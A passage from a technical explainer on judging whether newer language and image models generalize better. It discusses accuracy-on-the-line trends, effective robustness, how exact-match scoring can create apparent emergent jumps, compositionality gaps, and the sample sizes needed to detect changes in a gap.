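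Φ⁻¹(*b*) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(*a*) + (*s*/γσ) θ·Δ

In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to any direction chosen independently of it. The last term therefore shrinks roughly as 1/√*d*, and all the classifiers lie close to one line with slope α/γ. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a classifier with 97.7% accuracy on the original data gets 91.9% on the shifted data, and one with 84.1% gets 75.8%.

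The argument fails if a classifier has learned something about Δ. A model pretrained on other data that resembles the shifted test may have a θ that leans in the right direction, which puts it above the line. So a positive residual may mean that the model saw relevant data, and not that it handles unfamiliar inputs better in general. Real images do not form round clouds, and the researchers present this only as a starting point for a theory.

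### Where the line fails

On some shifts, accuracy on the original data predicts accuracy on the new data too poorly to give a trend line for judging a newer model. Miller and colleagues trained models to spot tumours in tissue slides from several hospitals in the Camelyon17 dataset, then tested them on slides from a hospital the models had not seen. Models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. The spread remained large after averaging each model over ten training runs. If a newer model scores 95% on the original hospitals and 80% on the new one, there is no typical value to compare the 80% with. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also gave a poor fit, with an R² of 0.44. When the researchers gave the noise the same statistical structure as the images, as their mathematical model suggested, the R² rose to 0.93.

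The relation can also be curved. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) describes moon-shaped patterns when the training data contain a spurious correlation, a feature that goes with the right answer in training but not elsewhere. A straight line fitted to half of a moon would predict the other half badly. The relation also curves on tests built from items that one particular model got wrong, such as ImageNet-A.

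The slope can even be negative. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found cases where models that did better on the original test did worse on the shifted one. They point out that researchers who select models by their original scores will miss the best models for the shifted test, and so may never notice the pattern.

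Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show how wrong labels can cause such a reversal. In one experiment, they trained a network to tell whether a handwritten digit was below five. They gave each digit a colour that partly matched its label, flipped some labels at random, and trained the network until it made no errors on the training set. They then tested it on digits with correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. When few labels were flipped, models that did better on the original data also did better on the shifted data, but when many were flipped, they did worse on it. The researchers also trained more than 400 models on satellite images, some with noise affecting half of the training labels. The reversal appeared only among the satellite models that had learned all of the noisy labels.

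Their explanation is that a model can memorise a wrong label only by relying on irrelevant details of that example, and those details change when the data shift. Models that stopped training before memorising the noise kept a positive correlation. In a simplified simulation, a larger training set made the problem worse because it contained more wrong labels at the same error rate. This matters for large models, whose training data come from the web and contain many errors, although the experiments used far more label noise than a carefully built dataset would have.

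A strong positive correlation between original and shifted accuracy can hide a reversal in part of the data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to tell normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones and tested them on X-rays from another hospital system. The correlation across models was 0.86. The researchers then searched for the test images on which the correlation was most negative, and found a subset of 55,000, out of 71,433, where it was −0.60. Because such a search can find a negative correlation by chance, they chose the images with one group of models and checked the result with another. Random subsets of the images kept the positive correlation. Patients with certain conditions of the membrane around the lungs were more common in the selected subset, so a newer model could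 follow the overall trend while getting worse for them. The problem was much smaller on a set of drawings, where the largest such subset held only 6% of the images.

### Which test counts as the original?

Even with a good fit, the result depends on which test is used as the original. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, learns to match images with their captions and can then classify images "zero-shot", without training on labelled examples of the classes. It seemed to have remarkable effective robustness. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) argue that this apparent robustness came mostly from using ImageNet as the original test, because the older classifiers had trained on ImageNet, while CLIP had trained on captioned web images.

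Researchers compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP-style models trained on YFCC, a set of captioned photographs, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. With ImageNet as the original test, most of the YFCC models looked more robust, scoring higher on ImageNetV2 than the trend line for ImageNet models predicted. With a held-out sample of YFCC images as the original test, the ImageNet models looked more robust. In both cases, the models that looked more robust were the ones less familiar with the kind of images in the original test, because low accuracy on that test lowers the accuracy predicted for the shifted test.

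Shi and colleagues therefore predict *b* from both original tests at once:

logit β(*a*₁, *a*₂) = *w*₁ · logit(*a*₁) + *w*₂ · logit(*a*₂) + *c*

Predicting shifted accuracy from two tests instead of one replaces the line with a plane. For CLIP-style models trained on LAION, a larger collection of captioned web images, average effective robustness over four shifted tests was 6.0 points with ImageNet alone and 0.0 with both tests. An extra predictor always improves the fit to the models used in fitting, so downloaded models left out of the fit are a fairer check. For downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION, the average fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, though they were still 7.5 points above the plane on a test of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects.

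Someone who needs to classify sketches benefits from a model trained on sketches, whatever the plane predicts, and one could object that this comparison removes that benefit. But the benefit concerns *b*. Showing that CLIP's way of learning helps it generalize further beyond its own training data requires a comparison that allows for what the data contained, and in that comparison the advantage mostly disappears.

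Language models make this choice even harder. Shi and colleagues note that their method requires full knowledge of each model's training data, so it does not directly apply to models whose developers keep the data private. A benchmark of school maths problems may be close to one model's training data and far from another's, and the distance can change from one generation to the next. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes natural-language datasets as contaminated and poor at separating in-distribution from out-of-distribution tasks. Its experiments use artificial languages because the distance between them can be calculated.

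The idea still works when a model's training on a task is known. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) evaluated more than 350 models on 16 question-answering datasets in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*. In many cases, accuracy on the original data alone determined accuracy on the shifted data. Models that answered without task-specific training, or after seeing a few examples in the prompt, were more robust than models fully trained on the original dataset. For today's chatbots, neither test is clearly in-distribution, so a positive residual means only that the model does better on the second test than other models with the same score on the first.

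### How much does accuracy explain in language models?

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues make the strongest recent case that robustness follows from accuracy. They found that accuracy accounts for 92.4% of the variation in consistency, which rises by 1.05 points for each point of accuracy. They count a model as consistent on a question only if it gives the same answer to all 24 versions, which differ in wording, number of examples, added noise and a setting that controls randomness.

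Some of the link between accuracy and consistency is arithmetic, since a model that gets every version of a question right has also given the same answer every time. The researchers therefore calculated how consistent a model with the same accuracy would be if its successes on different versions were independent. On IMDB, a test of whether film reviews are positive, that baseline is 33% to 54%, while the real models were consistent on 81% to 94% of questions, which is more than independent successes would produce.

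Independence is a weak standard, though, because a model that answers one version of a question correctly will usually answer the others correctly too. A better comparison is a model that answers some questions correctly in every version and guesses afresh each time on the rest. On a two-option test like IMDB, such a model with 97% accuracy would be guessing on 6% of the questions and consistent on about 94%. With 95% accuracy, it would be consistent on about 90%. The real models are near these figures or somewhat below them. Each added point of accuracy would also raise such a model's consistency by two points on a two-option test and by 1.33 on a four-option one. We should therefore expect accuracy and consistency to be closely linked even if robustness is not a separate skill.

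Most of the 92.4% probably also reflects differences between tests. Average accuracy runs from 97% on IMDB, where all nine models score between 95% and 97%, to 45% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The fit mainly shows that models are steadier on easy tests than on hard ones. It is much weaker evidence about whether one of two models with the same score on the same test is steadier.

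The two gpt-oss models that the first section compared on BoolQ are both about 94% accurate, but the larger is consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%. Each figure rests on 100 questions, but the 22-point difference is more than three times its standard error. At that accuracy, a model that either knows the answer or guesses would be consistent on about 88% of the questions. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, a 6-point difference in accuracy goes with a 40% difference in consistency. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues treat such cases as exceptions to a strong trend. They tested no closed models and only light changes to the prompts, and they say that the trend may not hold for other kinds of shift.

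A study of 23 models seems to suggest the opposite. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, had a language model replace words in benchmark questions with synonyms and, separately, rearrange sentences without changing the words. On MMLU, synonyms lowered scores by 7.7 points on average and rearrangement by 1.6. Synonyms lowered larger models' scores more, with a correlation of 0.84 between the logarithm of a model's size and its drop. On a reading test and a test of clinical advice, larger models' scores fell less (correlations of −0.47 and −0.67).

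The MMLU result is weaker evidence against larger models than it looks. The smallest models score too close to chance to drop much. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters scores 25.7%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and drops by 0.9 points. Among better models, the comparison depends on how the drop is measured. Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters loses 9.7 points and the 235-billion version loses 9.4, but once scores are corrected for guessing, the small model loses 24% of its score and the large one 16%.

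Some of the drop may also come from the rewording itself. Kostić and colleagues told the rewriting model to keep technical terms, but in their printed example it changed the psychologist Abraham Maslow's "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", which might make even a person who had studied Maslow hesitate.

Other recent results on size are mixed. *MGSM-Pro* (2026), which changes the names and numbers in maths problems in several languages, reports that more capable recent models are more robust but finds no clear pattern with size. In Google's Gemma 3 family, larger models have a larger relative drop in accuracy. The paper suggests that training recipes may matter more than size, which is a reason to test generations directly.

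### Testing a new generation

You can test a new generation by fitting the line to older models only and seeing where the newer ones fall relative to it. If the fit includes the newer models, a strong one at the top of the range can pull the line towards itself, which hides its advantage.

The MMLU scores that Kostić and colleagues publish allow a rough version of this test for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, both released in 2025, with the synonym version as the shifted test. The baseline is 16 models from 2024 and 2025 that score above 55%. It includes the two small GPT-4.1 models but none of the models OpenAI released in August 2025. The logit line for these 16 models has a slope of 0.79, an intercept of −0.21 and an R² of 0.994.

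| Model | *a* (%) | *b* (%) | *a* − *b* | *b* predicted from *a* | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 69.9 | 62.1 | 7.8 | 61.2 | +0.9 |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.6 | 59.4 | 10.2 | 60.9 | −1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.7 | 72.4 | 8.3 | 71.5 | +0.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 80.0 | 70.7 | 9.3 | 70.8 | −0.1 |

A new model with ordinary robustness should fall within about 1.5 points of the line, so GPT-5 mini is typical and GPT-5 nano is on the lower edge. Neither shows signs of greater robustness to synonyms. The gpt-oss models, released the same month as GPT-5, are also slightly below the line, the larger by 1.0 point and the smaller by 0.4. These results cover only one kind of rewording on one exam, and other shifts could give a different answer.

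Larger models had larger drops, and much of this correlation reflects their higher accuracy. For a model of ordinary robustness, the same line predicts a drop of 7.3 points at an original accuracy of 60%, 8.7 at 70% and 9.2 at 80%, after which the drop starts to shrink.

The baseline models score between 57% and 86% on the original questions, so it would be risky to extend the line to a newer model that scores far above that range. Suppose a newer model scores 97% on the original questions and 90% on the synonym version. The logit line predicts 92.7% on the synonym version, so the model seems 2.7 points less robust than usual. But a straight line through the raw percentages fits the same 16 models almost as well (R² = 0.992) and predicts 86.6%, which would make the model 3.4 points more robust than usual. The two lines agree to within half a point at 70% and 80%, and the older data don't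 show which of them holds at 97%.

This problem is common because a newer model often beats every older one on the original test. The safest remedy is to compare an older and a newer model with nearly the same *a*, which requires no line. The two nano models are such a pair. Their original scores differ by 0.3 points, but the newer one scores 2.7 points lower on the reworded questions, which is more than chance would produce on nearly 16,000 questions. If no older model scores high enough, a smaller model from the new generation may match a large one from the old. Another option is a harder original test on which the newer model's score falls within the older models' range, though this needs a new shifted version and a new line.

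An advantage at one accuracy may not last at a higher one. Andreassen and colleagues tracked image models pretrained on large datasets as they were trained further on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. Partway through, the models rose well above the line, but by the end they had returned to it on the replicas of both tests, even though *a* and *b* had both kept rising. When they were furthest above the line, the models also got right about 10% of the images that every other model in the comparison got wrong, so the advantage was real at that point. None of the remedies the researchers tried preserved the advantage at high accuracy. If a newer model lies above the line at 75%, its more accurate successor may therefore lie on it.

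## Can the scoring rule make a gap appear to open or close?

Many tests give credit only when the whole answer is right, a rule that researchers call exact match. Under exact match, a ten-digit number with one wrong digit scores zero, the same as no answer at all. If each step of an answer succeeds with probability *p*, and the steps succeed or fail independently, a model gets an answer of *L* steps completely right with probability

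accuracy = *p*ᴸ

Shifted tests often have longer answers than the original, and this difference in length can open or close a gap by itself. Suppose the original test consists of two-step problems, the shifted test consists of ten-step problems, and a model gets each step right with probability *p* on both. If the steps are independent and an answer scores only when every step is right, the model's expected accuracy is *p*² on the original test and *p*¹⁰ on the shifted one. At *p* = 0.9, that is 81% and 35%.

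| *p* | *a* = *p*² (%) | *b* = *p*¹⁰ (%) | *a* − *b* (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25 | 0.1 | 25 |
| 0.80 | 64 | 11 | 53 |
| 0.95 | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| 0.99 | 98 | 90 | 8 |

If these rows were four generations of a model, the gap would double, then nearly halve, then almost disappear. Yet in every row the model is equally accurate on each step of short and long problems. As the accuracy per step, *p*, rises, the gap widens until *p* reaches about 0.82 and then narrows. The other four measures from the section on scales change too. The error ratio rises from 1.3 to 4.8, while the relative drop and the logit and probit differences fall. Only the accuracy per step shows no gap in any row, and we can recover it by taking the *L*th root of each score. In the second row, the square root of 0.64 and the tenth root of 0.107 are both 0.8.

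Exact match also distorts the gap when the two tests have answers of equal length. Suppose every answer has ten steps and the shifted test lowers step accuracy by 2 points. A model that falls from 90% to 88% per step scores 34.9% and 27.9% on the two tests, a gap of 7 points. A better model that falls from 99% to 97% per step scores 90.4% and 73.7%, a gap of 16.7 points. The better model's gap is more than twice as large, even though both models lose the same 2 points per step.

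Real steps are rarely independent, since one early mistake can spoil everything after it and a model can sometimes catch its own errors, so the formula is best used as a baseline. In the web-page experiment from the first section, Qwen3-8B's scores convert to 95% success per module on the small pages and 81% on the large ones. GPT-4o-mini's convert to 99% and 91%. The gaps shrink from 66 and 51 points to 14 and 8 points per module, so length explains only part of them.

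### Do abilities appear suddenly?

The same arithmetic is central to a dispute about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Scores on tasks that test such an ability stay near chance until models reach a certain size, then rise well above chance, so the rise can't be predicted from the trend among small models. If the task is a shifted test, the gap seems to close all at once.

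Three-digit addition is a typical case. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives accuracies of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Accuracy rises by about 6 points per doubling of size between the first two models, and by about 19 points per doubling between the second and the third. If we treat the answer as three independent digits, the accuracies per digit are 22%, 43% and 93%, and the gain per doubling falls from about 19 points to 13. Under this assumption, the acceleration in whole-answer accuracy comes entirely from cubing the per-digit accuracy.

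Wei and colleagues anticipated this explanation and thought it incomplete. They warned that exact match on long answers can make small, compounding gains look like a jump. But they pointed out that a jump in final answers does not explain why the quality of the intermediate steps also rises suddenly. Many of their examples were also classification tasks, which don't have long answers. On six tasks, however, they found that the probability small models assigned to the correct answer was already rising while their scores were still near chance.

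Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of measure creates most reported jumps. In their mathematical model, the average prediction error per token falls smoothly as models get larger, so the chance of getting each token right rises smoothly. The chance of getting all *L* tokens right is that chance raised to the power *L*, which stays nearly flat and then rises sharply. They acknowledge that tokens are not independent, but the model's curves resemble the published ones.

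Multiple-choice tests use a different threshold, giving a model full credit if the right option has the highest probability and no credit otherwise. The model's probability for the right option can therefore rise without changing its score until that option becomes the most probable.

To test the idea, Schaeffer and colleagues took GPT-3 models' answers to two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions and rescored them by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to reach the correct answer. The sharp rise became smooth. They also generated more test questions and found that even the small models scored above chance under exact match, which a short test had been too coarse to detect.

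They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language tasks. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that an earlier researcher had listed for it appeared under exact match or the usual multiple-choice score. Several jumps for Google's LaMDA models disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the ideal value, 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. They also produced a jump on purpose. Small networks that classified handwritten characters improved smoothly with size, but an ability seemed to emerge when the researchers gave credit only for getting three characters in a row right.

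The last experiment shows most directly that a scoring rule alone can create a jump. It does not show that every published jump arose this way, and Schaeffer and colleagues say they do not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

### Jumps that survive a smoother score

Berti and colleagues object to edit distance as a measure of arithmetic. The sum 4237 + 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 is one token away from the right answer but wrong by 7,000. They also argue that Schaeffer and colleagues hid some jumps by plotting accuracy on a logarithmic axis, and set too strict a threshold for counting a jump in the BIG-Bench analysis. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an emergence score of 8.5, below the threshold of 100. The objection to edit distance matters most for generalization gaps, because a partial-credit score can rise without any improvement in the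 skill that people care about.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) present stronger evidence against a pure measurement effect in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of text, and tracked each model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts that text. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, including the MMLU exam and the GSM8K maths problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, regardless of model size.

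"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" finds that accuracy on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam stays near chance until a model's pretraining loss falls below a threshold. The same threshold appears with two continuous measures, the probability of the right option and the Brier score. The Brier score, where lower is better, did improve before the threshold, but only because the models became less confident in wrong answers. They still did no better than 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 25%. A smooth curve in a continuous measure can therefore be as misleading as a jump in accuracy, unless the measure is compared with its own guessing level.

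Du and colleagues found a threshold at which improvement begins, after which scores climb gradually. This is consistent with an older model scoring at chance on a shifted test and a newer one having started to learn the skill, with no sudden jump between them. The threshold loss of 2.2 applies only to their training text, because losses measured on different text are not comparable.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all, since some appear in continuous measures and during single training runs. When a newer model's score on a shifted test jumps, we can't tell from the jump alone whether the choice of measure caused it.

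### The same recipe can succeed or fail

A curve of scores against model size usually has one trained model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets a network's starting values and the order of its training data. For one task, addition, they trained small networks on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, making this a shifted test based on length.

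At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some networks handling 40 digits well and others failing. A single seed followed across sizes could give a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on which cluster each network happened to land in. The most common result jumped at a certain size, while the share of networks scoring above 20% grew gradually.

The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous score, the worst prediction error on any token of the answer, so exact match did not cause them. They also found two clusters in a grammar task, in which small networks learned to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted two different rules, and the shifted test showed which one a network had learned. Of 80 six-layer networks, most scored 100% and some scored 0%. Three-layer networks clustered around 70%.

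Repeating this with full-sized language models would be too expensive, so the researchers took two Qwen2.5 models, reset their last layers to random values 80 times and trained them further on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the 0.5-billion-parameter model's runs split into a group that scored near 0%, which had not learned the multiple-choice format, and a group that scored 25% or above. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around chance or better every time. The smaller model's runs also split into two groups by prediction error on the exam, although the distribution of their error on the training text had a single smooth peak.

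This matters because a developer releases one model per generation. Suppose 40% of training runs with an older recipe produce a model that can handle long sums, and 60% do with a newer recipe. If we compare one run of each, there is a 36% chance that only the newer model succeeds, a 16% chance that only the older one does, and a 48% chance that both succeed or both fail. The gap could therefore seem to close, open or stay the same after a moderate improvement in the recipe. We don't know how far this applies to the largest models, because the experiments used small or partly reset networks, and the larger ones tended to succeed more reliably. A second training run from the developer would be the best check, but outsiders rarely get one.

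### When exact match is the right measure

Exact match is the right measure when a partly right answer is useless. A payment with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account, and a program that fails its tests doesn't work. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) make this point against Schaeffer and colleagues in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. They argue that smooth substitutes for exact match give little information about the score evaluators care about and do not explain why that score suddenly rises.

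For such uses, the gap under exact match is real however it arises. A model with a step accuracy of 0.8 fails 89% of ten-step tasks, and its successor at 0.99 fails only 10%, so someone who needs ten-step tasks done has good reason to switch. But the newer model has not improved specifically at handling long problems, because in this example its advantage is the same on every step.

A report that makes the second claim should give accuracy separately for each answer length. Under the formula, log accuracy is *L* times ln *p*, so a plot of log accuracy against length should be a straight line through zero. A newer model with more accurate steps has a flatter line. If accuracy on long answers falls well below the line, as it did on the web pages, the model has some further difficulty with length. Evaluators should also choose any partial-credit measure before they see the results. Schaeffer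 and colleagues showed that the choice of measure can easily create or remove a jump, and someone who tries several measures can usually find one that gives the preferred answer.

### Testing a model that gives no probabilities

Several of the continuous measures above require the probability a model assigns to each token, but many companies return only text. Edit distance and the number of correct digits can be calculated from text alone, but they have the weakness that Berti and colleagues describe. Evaluators can also ask each step as a separate question and calculate step accuracy directly.

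Asking the same question many times can also reveal very low success rates. Hu and colleagues' method, PassUntil, draws random answers until a fixed number *r* of them are right, then estimates the chance of success as *r*/*K*, where *K* is the number of answers drawn. With up to 100,000 answers per question, they detected success rates of about 1 in 100,000 in small models that would have scored zero on an ordinary test. These rates rose steadily with model size, and they extended the trend to predict a 2.4-billion-parameter model's score at writing code to within 0.05%.

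The paper points out that sampling can be better than token probabilities even when those are available, because adding up the probabilities of all the correct answers is usually impossible. A problem may have many valid solutions, and a model can produce the same text from different tokens. In GPT-4's vocabulary, for example, the string "123" can be one, two or three tokens.

PassUntil overestimates the chance of success on average when *r* is small, and Hu and colleagues set *r* as low as 1 or 2 to save computation. If the true chance is 1% and *r* is 1, the average estimate is about 4.7%. With *r* of at least 2, the alternative formula (*r* − 1)/(*K* − 1) removes this bias. The overestimate is largest for weak models, so it can shrink the apparent difference between generations. PassUntil also doesn't suit multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses among four options soon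 passes. It estimates how often a randomly sampled answer is right, which may differ from the accuracy of the model's most likely answer.

### The compositionality gap

Asking for the steps separately lets us measure the compositionality gap from the first section. The gap is the share of two-step questions that a model gets wrong as a whole, counting only those where it answers both steps correctly on their own. Press and colleagues introduced the measure in 2022 with OpenAI's GPT-3 models.

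Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the gap in newer models in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, using exact match on 100 questions from each of four tasks. One task was to name the birth year of a book's author, and another was to add 100 to a number and double the result.

| Comparison | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion to 405 billion parameters | 72% to 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion to 32 billion parameters | 74% to 49% |
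| DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model R1 | 41% and 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% and 18% |

Each increase in size brought a smaller improvement, and Llama 3 showed none between its 70-billion-parameter model and the 405-billion-parameter version trained to follow instructions. The largest proportional difference was between GPT-4o and o4-mini. A reasoning model can write down the author's name before it looks for the birth year, which turns a two-step question into two simple ones. But o4-mini is proprietary, and Khandelwal and Pavlick decline to say what caused its improvement. They describe each reasoning model as the same generation as the model it is compared with, so none of these four comparisons shows the effect of a new generation.

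Comparing generations raises a further problem, because each model's gap is measured on a different set of questions, those where it gets both steps right. Suppose an older model gets both steps right on 40 of 100 questions and answers 24 of those 40 two-step questions correctly, a gap of 40%. Its successor gets both steps right on 90 questions, including the same 40, and answers 50 of the 90 correctly, a gap of 44%. If those 50 correct answers cover 32 of the older model's 40 questions and 18 of the 50 whose steps are newly learned, the gap on the 40 shared questions has halved, from 40% to 20%. The newer model's overall gap is larger because it now knows the steps of harder questions.

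The simplest remedy is to compute both gaps on the questions for which both models answer each step correctly when asked separately, and to report how many there are. These questions will tend to be easy, so the result may not hold for the rest. A test whose separate steps nearly every model answers correctly avoids most of the problem. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) uses 20 such questions. Three small models, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families, each gave at least 19 of the 20 correct answers for either step, but solved only 11 or 12 of the combined questions. Their typical error was to give the answer to the first step, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

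Another way to keep the denominator constant is to divide by all the questions. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) do this in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* with 354 maths problems, which another model had broken into intermediate steps. They gave each model eight attempts at every step and counted the step as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. A problem counts towards their composition gap if the model solves every step alone but never solves the problem, even when given the list of steps and their answers. For six models with 8 to 671 billion parameters, the gap was 33% to 48% of the problems, or 24% to 37% after the researchers removed likely grading errors.

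With all problems in the denominator, a model that fails more of the steps can have a smaller composition gap, because a problem counts toward the gap only if the model solves its steps. The gap could therefore grow when a newer model learns the missing steps. The test also leaves out a separate question for the last step, which combines the intermediate results, because its answer would give away the solution. Some failures may therefore come from a hard last step rather than from trouble with composition. The researchers also chose the problems partly because a base version of Qwen3-8B failed them while solving their steps, so the shares describe a deliberately difficult set.

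Part of an ordinary compositionality gap can come from errors compounding over steps, as in *p*ᴸ. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of getting each step right on each attempt and no trouble combining steps. It will get both steps of a two-step question right 81% of the time, even if it got both right when asked separately. Its compositionality gap is then 19%, and at 98% per step it would be 4%. Asking every question several times would show how reliable the steps are, and only failures beyond those expected from unreliable steps point to a problem with combining them.

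The choice of questions also changes the result. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reports failure rates of at most 18% on its own two-step questions when the model answers both steps correctly, far below most of the figures in the table. A model can also answer a two-step question correctly without combining the two facts. One example, from Yang, Kassner and colleagues' *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, is the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model that has often seen her name near "United States" may give the right answer without knowing the year. The researchers therefore leave out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. Without such a filter, a newer model trained on more text could have a smaller gap because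 it has learned more shortcuts.

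## Is the change in the gap larger than the noise?

A model will score a little higher or lower by chance on a second test written in the same way. A claim that a gap has shrunk depends on four scores, two for each model, and chance affects all of them, so the change in the gap is much less certain than any single score.

Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from an endless supply, like the one that defined *A* and *B* in the first section. The standard error is the typical distance between a model's score on the sample and its accuracy on the whole supply. For *n* independent questions marked right or wrong, and an accuracy of *p*,

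standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

A score of 80% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of 1.3 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.5 points, either side of the score. Intervals calculated this way contain the true accuracy for about 95% of samples.

### The standard error of a change

Let *a*₁ and *b*₁ be the older model's accuracies on the original and shifted tests, and *a*₂ and *b*₂ the newer model's. The gap has narrowed by

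*D* = (*a*₁ − *b*₁) − (*a*₂ − *b*₂)

If the errors in the four scores are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard errors) add up, even though the formula subtracts some of the scores. With *n* questions in each test,

standard error of *D* = √([*a*₁(1 − *a*₁) + *b*₁(1 − *b*₁) + *a*₂(1 − *a*₂) + *b*₂(1 − *b*₂)] / *n*)

Suppose the older model scores 80% and 70%, the newer one scores 90% and 83%, and each test has 1,000 questions. The gap falls from 10 points to 7. The four terms in the square brackets are 0.16, 0.21, 0.09 and 0.141, which add up to 0.601, so the standard error of *D* is 2.5 points. The 95% interval for the change runs from −1.8 to 7.8, so the scores are consistent with a gap that shrank by nearly 8 points or grew by nearly 2.

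Researchers call a change statistically significant at the 5% level if a change that large would appear less than 5% of the time when the true change is zero. That is nearly the same as asking whether the 95% interval excludes zero, and here it doesn't. Power is the chance that a test will detect a change that is really there. If the gap has truly narrowed by 3 points, two tests of 1,000 questions will detect this only about 23% of the time. To reach the usual target of 80%, each test needs

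*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.601 / 0.03² ≈ 5,200 questions

The smallest change that a comparison will detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors, or 6.9 points with 1,000 questions. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% significance level, and 0.84, for 80% power. Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions.

A small test also exaggerates the changes it detects. With 1,000 questions, a measured change is significant only if it is at least 4.8 points. If the gap truly narrowed by 3 points, every significant result showing a narrowing will overstate it by at least 60%.

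The same method works on other scales. The variance of each accuracy's logit is about 1/[*np*(1 − *p*)]. The logit gap widened by 0.07, from 0.54 for the older model to 0.61 for the newer one, and the standard error of this change is 0.17. The percentage-point gap narrowed, but both changes are well within the noise.

### Comparing the models question by question

The formula above assumes that the two models' errors are independent, but models that answer the same questions tend to miss the same ones. An unusually hard sample lowers both scores, so much of its effect cancels when the scores are compared. Miller therefore recommends a paired comparison, which takes the difference between the two models' scores on each question and calculates the standard error of those differences.

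If the two models' scores on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5, both models would be right on 780 of the 1,000 original questions and both wrong on 80. Only the newer model would be right on 120, and only the older model on 20. These 140 questions account for all of the difference between the models' scores. With pairing, detecting a 3-point change in the gap takes 2,700 questions per test instead of 5,200.

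If the shifted test is a perturbed variant of the original, questions can also be paired across the two tests. This helps only if a model's scores on the two versions of a question are more strongly correlated than two different models' scores on those versions. The last row of the table is based on assumed correlations of 0.7 between the same model's scores on the two versions and 0.5 between every other pair of scores.

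| Comparison | Standard error with 1,000 questions per test | Smallest change detected 80% of the time | Questions per test to detect 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages only | 2.5 points | 6.9 points | 5,200 |
| Same questions for both models | 1.8 points | 4.9 points | 2,700 |
| Same questions, and variants matched to originals | 1.4 points | 3.8 points | 1,600 |

A test can be large enough to compare two models but too small to compare their gaps. Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions, which is roughly what a paired comparison needs to detect a 3-point difference between two models on one test. In the example, detecting that difference would take about 1,100 original questions, while detecting a 3-point change in the gap would take about 2,700 questions on each test.

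Pairing requires the result for every question, and companies often publish only averages. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a paper on a software library for such comparisons, reanalysed nine models' published MMLU scores without pairing. Even with 14,042 questions, three of the eight differences between models adjacent in the ranking were not significant after a correction for the 36 possible comparisons among the nine models. Those three differences, of 0.8 to 1.3 points, would each have been significant at the 5% level if tested alone.

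The correction is necessary because someone who tests for a narrower gap on ten unrelated benchmarks, each at the 5% level, has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm even if no gap has changed.

### Questions that come in groups

The formulas also assume that the questions are independent. Shifted tests often break this assumption because they include many questions about one passage or many variants of one problem. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably miss several questions about it, so each extra question adds less information than an independent one would.

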